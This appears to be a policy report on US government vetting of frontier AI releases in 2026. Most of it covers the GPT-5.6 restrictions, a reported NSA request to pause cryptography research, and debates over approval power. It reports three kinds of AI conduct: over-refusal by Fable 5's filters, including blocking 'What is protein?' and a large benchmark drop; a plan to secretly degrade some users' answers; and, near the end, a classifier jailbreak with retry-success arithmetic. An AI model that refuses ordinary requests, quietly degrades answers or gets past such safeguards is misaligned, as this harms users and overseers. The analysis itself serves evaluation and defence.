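OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since about late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

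The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

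A source said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI gave a milder assessment, saying that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 versions, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and did not reach the "critical" level in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Both descriptions could be true, because "Mythos-like" is not a measured level. The order created an NSA benchmark to measure this and identify such models, but it wasn't due until August, so officials were restricting a model before they had finished the test.

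The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it had sent officials a list. But Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants, so the memo is probably the better description. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release but had not anticipated restrictions this severe.

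The company complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users and cyber defenders, and it called the preview a short-term step while the administration developed a repeatable procedure. Altman had told employees at a staff meeting on 24 June that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported.

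On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the date that night. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported this on 8 July and described the government and the leading companies as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, speaking to CNBC that day, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

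The sequence was close to the one in section 3. Officials had the model for about a month, then a small group of partners had it for 13 days before the public release. The public launch came about six weeks after the first previews, so anyone who thought the executive order meant 30 days before public release would have expected the model well before it came.

The selection of partners differed from the text of the order, under which developers and officials "collaborate" on the choice. If officials approved each customer, they could veto any of them.

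### Reviews of later models

The reviews continued after the summer. Curi reported on 6 October, citing unnamed sources, that the government had used the voluntary process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI "and now Google", and that the Commerce Department managed it. In August, no single department had been in charge. The NSA may still decide which models are covered while Commerce deals with the companies. Curi does not name the models, so the report is good evidence that all three leading American developers have taken part, but not of how long officials spent on a GPT-6 model, Gemini 4 or Fable 5.1, or whether they asked for changes. It also predates some of the autumn's releases, including Fable 5.2.

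OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra, its first GPT-6 model, had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which GPT-5.6 had not. It still planned a broad release and would at first limit only the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had used a similar arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, yet the public faced fewer restrictions when it launched. This may be because companies and officials had learned to restrict particular abilities, which damages a product less than holding back the whole model.

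On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) made the much stronger claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

"Pulled back" could partly refer to the well-known cases of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. "Rejected" would be new, because the order doesn't give officials the power to reject a model. VandeHei names no models, dates or officials, so a rejection could mean a formal refusal, a request for better safeguards or a delay of a few days. The claim is plausible after GPT-5.6, but it is weaker evidence than the documented cases.

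### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the government's influence seemed to extend beyond model releases to research. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story: the agency made the request some weeks earlier and also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. By 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

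In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

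They neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Including that argument would be odd if nobody had suggested slowing down, so the statement gives some indirect support to the *Times* report.

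VandeHei also reported the request but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. According to this account, Google had made similar but less extensive progress, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) then reported the agency's denial on 8 December. Both news organisations that reported the request relied on unnamed sources. Their accounts may conflict less with the NSA's than they appear to, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still sincerely believe that it was not slowing AI.

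If the NSA did make the request, that request went beyond section 3. The order covers the testing of models and access to them before release, but it contains no procedure for pausing a line of research. A developer that received such a request would have no framework, even a secret one, setting out how long the pause should last or what would end it.

### Is the process voluntary?

The order does not legally require developers to submit models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that it could not, because the president would need a statute to impose that duty and the order invokes none. It predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no statutory basis. That would require a developer to sue, and a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next launch has a strong reason not to.

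OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It presented its agreement as voluntary and contrasted its position with Anthropic's, and legally it was right. But Altman told his staff that agreeing was the fastest way to a wide release, which implies he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay, although the order gives nobody the power to impose one.

The obvious candidate for that power is an export-control letter. Commerce had just shown that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon, and Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, was also the cabinet secretary who wanted assurance about GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the June controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day GPT-5.6 came out, reached a similar view. Its author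 thought events had confirmed his or her argument, made when Trump signed the order, that it really set up an involuntary approval system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk.

However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of an export order cannot explain why that work began. No public evidence shows that any official threatened OpenAI with such an order. Companies may also take part because they want the government's help with testing or hope that a review will protect them from a sudden suspension later. Ropes & Gray noted in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an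 industry joins, even without threats. A company that stayed out might then have to explain to customers, or to a court after an accident, why it skipped a check that its competitors had accepted.

Fear of an export order probably explains the terms OpenAI accepted better than it explains the company's cooperation. OpenAI was already willing to show officials its model. It was reluctant to let them approve its customers one at a time, but agreed within two weeks of seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

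The closest precedent for refusing a review came on the afternoon of 12 June, when Anthropic let the deadline pass and the export order followed within hours. That case concerned models already on the market, and officials believed they had an emergency. A developer that turned down a routine review might get a milder response. Refusing would be riskier for Anthropic than for its competitors, because Lutnick can restore its licence requirement if it breaks its commitments of 30 June. OpenAI and Google are under no published condition of this kind, and the pressure on them comes from Anthropic's example.

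## Three positions on government power over model releases

Whether this pressure on developers is a problem depends on how much power the government should have over releases. Trump administration officials want to be able to stop a release immediately under existing laws. Free-market critics think developers should not need government approval to release models. A third group, which includes Anthropic, would let the government block a dangerous model, but only under a public law that requires evidence and allows an appeal.

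### Stopping a release with existing powers

No official has published a full defence of the June order, so the case for it comes from letters, interviews and a congressional hearing. It starts from the fact that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once an attacker has used it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it runs as an online service. But if someone had used it on Thursday to write an exploit for a hospital's software, the exploit would still have worked after the model went offline on Friday. A foreign intelligence service could keep a list of software flaws and use it for years. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign intelligence services using the model, Freifeld of Reuters reported.

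If a suspension is a mistake, the government can end it with another letter. In June, the government's first call and the letter were about four hours apart, and BIS withdrew the controls 18 days later. An ordinary regulation usually takes months, and an act of Congress often takes longer. Officials also say they tried persuasion first, and one called the export controls "a last resort" in a Politico account quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

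Officials argue that firms then cooperate. Lutnick gave Anthropic as his example in September, when a reporter asked him whether he trusted Amodei. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, while the models were still offline, that the company had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability".

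Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, linked export controls to cooperation more directly at the House hearing on 14 July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order, S&P Global reported. This is probably the closest any official has come to publicly acknowledging that the voluntary review depends partly on a threat.

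Kessler considers threats useful because they can change how companies behave. In his prepared testimony, he complained that many businesses used to treat export penalties as a cost of doing business and "not a reason to change behavior". He reported that BIS had raised its total fines from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and he asked Congress to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He presumably meant that officials can respond to a new danger faster by acting case by case than by writing a rule first.

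Nothing in this arrangement stops officials from being wrong, or from using the power against a company they dislike. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Pramila Jayapal pointed to the risk of ad hoc enforcement. A commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that this or any later administration could now use the same tool against any developer that becomes inconvenient, without having to show harm.

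The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model and clear a rival's because his family had invested in the rival. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the current system outsiders might not find out if one did.

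Officials have two answers to this. One is that the discretion is temporary. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When a member asked whether public, industry-wide rules would follow, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." But the framework that officials completed a few weeks later was still secret in mid-October, which makes this answer less convincing than it was in July.

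Companies can also go to court to correct an abuse. In August, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, Axios reported. But that ruling came months after the Pentagon acted, and a frontier model could be out of date by the time its developer won a similar case.

Kessler's own evidence also helps his critics. He cites several carmakers that decided, after talking to BIS, to remove technology linked to foreign adversaries from their American vehicles. Those carmakers were responding to a published rule that applies to the whole industry and has separate deadlines for software (model year 2027) and hardware (2030). They therefore knew what the government wanted and when, which AI developers would also like to know.

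### No government approval

The case against approval predates the June order. In early May, *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a review of AI models before release. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said that new models should go through a process and come out once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Free-market think tanks attacked the idea within days. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted that compulsory vetting would do little for security and greatly harm innovation and competition.

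The most developed argument is in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute. Loesel argues that a developer cannot earn money from a new model before releasing it, so officials who control the release can ask for almost anything in return. Their first condition might be reasonable, such as proof that the model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon. But a later administration could use the same power to make a company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

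Loesel cites China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Loesel writes that officials designed these reviews as a light requirement for after release. But regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model agreed with "core socialist values", and registration turned into licensing. Courts and free-speech law would make the same development harder in the United States. Still, some outside the free-market right share the fear. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of release.

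The second worry is about competition, since a company with hundreds of lawyers and a Washington office can handle a government review far more easily than a start-up can. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published before the June order, reaches a similar conclusion from a very different political starting point. It argues that leading companies may prefer a system based on officials' discretion, as long as they have good access to those officials, because they can help write the rules and then use the government's authority to keep competitors out. The essay notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to position themselves to become trusted partners.

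Approval could also slow American companies down and drive away customers abroad. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, predicts that companies will delay new models if they think the government might suspend them without warning. The R Street Institute thinks the June order made a case for building AI systems outside the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote after the order that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

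Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, prefers the traditional American approach to computing, in which companies release products freely and face penalties if those products cause harm. He described that approach as "ex-post and responsive in character" in an article reproduced by the campaign group Encode. He has criticised both sides of the June dispute. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him accusing Anthropic of inviting "far-reaching controls of frontier models" and calling the government's action "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

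Opponents of approval may still support testing. Loesel wants developers to keep voluntarily giving models with materially new abilities to CAISI a few weeks before release. He takes this proposal from Ball and Frazier (2026), who argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require vetting but could achieve much of the same result with its existing tools.

If testing is voluntary, though, a developer could release a model even after tests find a serious danger. Penalties after the fact work best when a company can pay for the damage it causes. No AI company could compensate a country for an attack that shut down its hospitals or emptied its intelligence archives, and a court might blame the hacker instead of the developer. Transformer argues that the government should oversee truly dangerous models because private companies should not decide what risks society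 bears.

The events of June also pose a problem for Loesel's proposal, because something like it was already in place. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, but they did not prevent the jailbreak that Amazon found, and voluntary testing did not stop the administration from using compulsory powers three days later.

Opponents of approval can reply that developers have their own reasons to be careful. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April without being ordered to. Anthropic also said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, so opponents can argue that the clearest damage in the affair came from the government's response. The government can also prosecute the people who commit attacks, as Trump told the attorney general to do in his executive order.

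This is a good reply to licensing every new model, but a weaker one to a power that officials would use only in rare emergencies. Anthropic is an unusually cautious company and had a lead over its competitors when it showed restraint in April, so its example isn't much of a guide to what a developer would do if it were behind and running out of money.

### A power to block under a public statute

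Amodei published his proposal on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out and two days before the order. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Qualified outside testers would have to examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

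Anthropic held to this view when the government ordered it to suspend access to its own models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company said the June order met none of those principles.

Others want a statute for different reasons. The Center for American Progress distrusts Trump in particular, citing his administration's attempts to punish critics. But it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Center would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, along with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These protections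 would apply whichever law officials relied on, so the government could not avoid them by returning to export controls.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is more concerned with what happens before an emergency. She points out that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. She wants the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, and to let accredited private organisations work inside the companies to check that they do. These organisations would call in federal or state enforcers if a company broke its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the September request to publish the White House framework, also wants enforceable rules.

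In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump administration, uses the real FDA to explain what a statute can add. Congress has set out the reasons for which the FDA can reject a medicine. The agency has to tell the company in writing what is wrong with the medicine, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then in court. If similar rules had covered Fable 5, Lutnick would have had to explain what the jailbreak allowed an attacker to do, and Anthropic would have had to respond. That would have made it harder for officials to issue the order on a weak case, and for a company to defend its conduct if it had really dismissed a serious danger.

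Anthropic is a party to the dispute and has an interest in how it ends. A statute with a right of appeal would have helped it in June, and compulsory testing would cost a small competitor proportionally more than it would cost Anthropic. David Sacks has accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening politicians into writing rules that suit it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on the day of Amodei's essay, predicted more accusations of this kind. Out of Control suggests that Anthropic might see the June order as a partial win, because it set a precedent for the government to block a release.

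The timing counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because it called for a government power to block models when its own had just gone on sale and would have been among the first candidates. But a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it, and OpenAI wants compulsory evaluations too. When two leading developers both ask for regulation, it is reasonable to look closely at who else would have to pay for it. The Center for American Progress and Trahan do not stand to gain in this way, which is a reason to judge the proposal on its merits.

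A more difficult problem for this position is that evidence, written reasons and appeals take weeks or months, while an attacker with a working jailbreak needs only hours. The harm may come before the ruling if officials have to prove their case first. But if they can act first and prove it later, the company may lose weeks of business to a mistake, which is roughly what Anthropic says happened in June.

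Advocates of a statute mostly accept the second of these drawbacks and try to limit it. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes giving officials a temporary power to suspend a model immediately, after which they would have to disclose their reasons and defend them before a judge. A bad decision could still hurt the company, but not indefinitely. How well this worked would depend on how short the deadlines were.

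Loesel's objection also applies to a checkpoint created by Congress. A hostile administration could appoint its own people to run it, and an appeal is of limited use to a company that is afraid of annoying its regulator. The best reply is that a checkpoint has existed since June anyway. If Congress does nothing, companies still won't be able to release models freely, and the checkpoint will have no rules. That argument has persuaded several people who initially opposed approval.

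### Mixed views

In May, Ball argued for voluntary testing. After the June order, he wrote that developers now needed explicit approval from the government, whatever the executive order promised, and that he couldn't pretend to be angry about it. He thought a model as powerful as Mythos affected the sovereignty of the state, so its developer could not expect to stay out of politics. He also thought Anthropic had been naive to release Fable 5 without more caution while it was fighting the Pentagon. Yet he found the June order itself hard to defend, and the law firm Steptoe quotes him calling it "simply cartoonish".

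Ball wants a law that restrains both the companies and the government, without creating an "FDA for AI". He thinks elected politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair, such as whether a company may secretly make its model give worse answers to some users. (Anthropic had planned to do this to people using Fable 5 for advanced AI research, but backed down after complaints.) In his view, politicians are bad at judging how dangerous a particular jailbreak is, especially in a hurry and when they already dislike the company. Following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, he would have the public's elected representatives decide how much risk to accept and leave the technical judgments to competing private bodies supervised by the government.

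Ball's position is close to Trahan's on outside checkers and to Anthropic's on the need for a statute. One weakness of his approach is that private bodies competing for developers' business might be lenient to win it, which public supervision would have to prevent. Ball also now has an interest in the outcome, since he has joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

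Before that he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and he is probably the author of its essay of 26 June. The essay's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. This is a criticism of the current system, but the essay's opening points do not reject government review itself. Someone who shares the complaint could want either clear licensing rules or no licensing at all.

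Other free-market writers have moved in the same direction as Ball. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and says an AI version would probably be used to punish companies that politicians dislike. But he thinks the White House's informal system may be worse, because under a formal one the government at least has to give public reasons and allow appeals. He asks Congress for a statutory system that covers only significant risks. Out of Control also wants a statute, with the system run by civilian authorities rather than the military. Neither supports licensing, but both argue that rules would limit the damage a bad process does.

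Sacks is harder to classify. He reportedly delayed the executive order but defended the export controls as a reluctant step. These positions are consistent if the action against Anthropic was a one-off, but less so if, as Kessler told Congress, every other developer was supposed to learn from it.

### The questions that divide them

In a letter of 18 June, House members from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions, which cover many of the facts the disagreement depends on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, who evaluated it, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked what would have to change for the department to restore access, and who would decide.

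One question is whether other models that remained available, including open-weight models, had the same dangerous ability as Anthropic's. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything described in the report Anthropic saw. If so, the order took little away from attackers, and June is a poor example of an emergency that justified acting without a process. If the jailbreak gave attackers something new, the officials' haste is much easier to defend, and opponents of approval have to explain what they would have done that Friday about a real danger.

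The speed of testing also matters, most of all to supporters of a statute, because a law that requires evidence is useful only if testers can produce it in time. If competent testing takes months, Congress would have to choose between long delays and letting officials act on suspicion, and opponents of approval would cite that choice in support of their position.

It is also unclear how much companies would cooperate without a threat. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes the companies and the government praising each other's cooperation after a scramble that involved export-control threats and some disagreement between agencies. The GPT-5.6 case partly supports both Loesel and Kessler, since OpenAI offered early access before the June order but accepted government approval of its customers only after it.

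The main legal question is whether export-control law covers access to an online model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review blog called it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. If a court rejected the order's legal basis, officials who want to stop releases at once would need a new law as much as Anthropic does, and the argument would be about its contents. If a court upheld it, a future statute would have to limit the export power explicitly, or officials could keep using that power and ignore the procedure the statute created.

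A statute could also face a constitutional challenge. Out of Control cites critics who see the June controls as a "prior restraint", a government ban on expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. If judges treated a model's release as a form of speech, the same objection could apply to a law requiring advance approval, even one with public standards and a right of appeal.

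## How serious the jailbreak was, and how severity can be measured

Anthropic's defence in June was that attackers could get the same help from other public models, so the jailbreak added nothing to the danger.

### What weaker models could do

To support that defence, Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks in Amazon's report. On 30 June it announced that many of them could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. It named its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

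Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration of the single exploit in the report. Besides the three above, the company listed GPT-5.4 and four more of its own models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

Mythos Preview had its largest lead in exploit development, so the exploit looked like the most worrying part of Amazon's report. But some flaws are far easier to exploit than others, and Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to turn flaws into working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox tests. If Opus 4.6 could match Fable 5 on Amazon's example, the example was probably nothing like the work that had made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview. That fits Anthropic's earlier description of the flaws as minor and already known.

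The specific answers in Amazon's report probably gave attackers little or nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result, but it named two competitors' models, and officials had the report. They could have quickly repeated the comparison and announced it if the result did not hold up.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Anthropic checked whether other models could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. Even if those results were harmless, a more ambitious user might have got harmful ones with the same technique.

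A better test would start from flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Testers would use the technique on Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws it revealed. A high count would mean that any subscriber could have used some of the abilities Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders, while a count of zero would mean the jailbreak reached only ordinary abilities. Anthropic may have run a test of this kind, since it wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The only test it describes, however, is the comparison on Amazon's examples.

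The announcement also does not say how often each model succeeded. "Could identify" describes both a model that finds a flaw on the first try and one that finds it on the fiftieth, among many false alarms, though the second is much less useful to an attacker. Because the flaws were already known, some models may also have seen descriptions of them in training, so recognising them is poor evidence of an ability to find new ones. That applies to Fable 5 as much as to the others, so it weakens both the case that the jailbreak was dangerous and the case that it wasn't.

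Neither the government nor Amazon appears to have published a conflicting technical account. The officials' claim in Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full cyber abilities is hard to reconcile with an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write, unless the other companies they mentioned found something different. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Feedbagel's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after U.S. export control order*, a news aggregator's summary, reports the White House view that the company put its consumer model ahead of safety. That complaint about Anthropic's priorities doesn't address what the jailbreak could do.

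Amazon reviewed the evidence with Anthropic after the order and did not publicly object to the results, though as an investor it would have had reasons to keep any objection private.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had worked only on requests that the classifiers were blocking as a precaution. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a guide to how it sorts cybersecurity requests by risk.

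Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and breaking into a client's network with permission. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 should still refuse it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, mostly help defenders. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

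A perfect classifier would block every prohibited and high-risk request and allow everything else. Real classifiers make mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic sets them to block a large share of low-risk requests as well, and they also block some benign ones. These extra blocked requests form a safety margin. A user who gets one of them past the classifier has bypassed a safeguard but has not obtained help with anything high-risk or prohibited. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

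Most of Amazon's finding seems to belong in this strip. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, so under the guide, finding them counts as a low-risk use.

The exploit is harder to classify. In its guide, Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So one of Amazon's results was of a type the classifiers are supposed to stop, even if this example was trivial. Anthropic left this out on 30 June when it wrote that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Its definition of a minor jailbreak includes techniques that sometimes reach ambiguous requests, so it could arguably cover this one. But it would have been more accurate to say that the safeguards failed to stop something they were meant to stop, with very small consequences.

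Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws but not "high-uplift" ones, meaning those that other widely available models would miss. This boundary is also hard to apply in practice, because a request to check a file looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. The classifiers can also screen the answer, where the flaw is visible, but then a small model has to judge how hard the flaw was to find. A wide margin avoids some of these judgments by blocking more requests.

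Fable 5's filters also block harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of a false alarm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, reports that when testers counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Most of that drop presumably comes from the biology and chemistry filters, so it reflects Anthropic's general caution more than the cyber margin.

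### The repaired classifier

Anthropic's fix after the order again widened the range of requests that are blocked, which also led to more false alarms. The company says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time.

A 99% block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%. Anthropic's figure is "over" 99%, so the true rate could be much better. If only 0.1% of attempts got through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be less than 10%.

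The attempts would not be independent in practice. If the classifier reacts to the same words in the same way each time, repeating a blocked prompt won't help and 63% is too high. If the attacker learns from each refusal and changes the wording, 63% may be too low. Anthropic might also notice the pattern and close the account before the hundredth attempt.

Anthropic responds to this arithmetic by saying that in the few cases that get past the new classifier, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This is a reasonable reply, because a 63% chance of getting useless information is not much of a threat, and weaker models could match even the full answers in Amazon's report. But it depends on Anthropic's own reading of the answers that got through, and the company doesn't say how many it examined. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that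 Amazon reported, so it gives no estimate of how many other techniques would work.

The best support for the safeguards as a whole is CAISI's favourable opinion of both the old and new versions. CAISI does not appear to have published this opinion itself, and Anthropic's account of it gives no success rate, number of hours or list of what the testers tried. The opinion can still be compatible with Amazon's discovery, because safeguards that usually take a great deal of work to get past can have a weak spot that gives access to something minor.

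Outside tests mostly agree. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reported in July that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks, while two rival models could each be jailbroken for under $300. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) confirmed jailbreaks in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. Both studies covered dangers besides hacking, and FAR.AI probably tested the repaired Fable 5, so neither can establish how vulnerable the June version was.

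### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. The early July guide includes a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and says the government has given feedback.

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

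| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
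| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps expert hackers or only beginners. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models it takes to reproduce the jailbreak. If only a very gifted prompter could reproduce a jailbreak, but its output would impress a professional hacker, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

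The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0, regardless of the other axes.

People can also raise the calculated level if they think the formula has missed something, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a score. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Or it may combine with other known jailbreaks to do more damage. This rule makes it harder for a developer to argue down an embarrassing score.

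Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding rates CJS-0. Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there.

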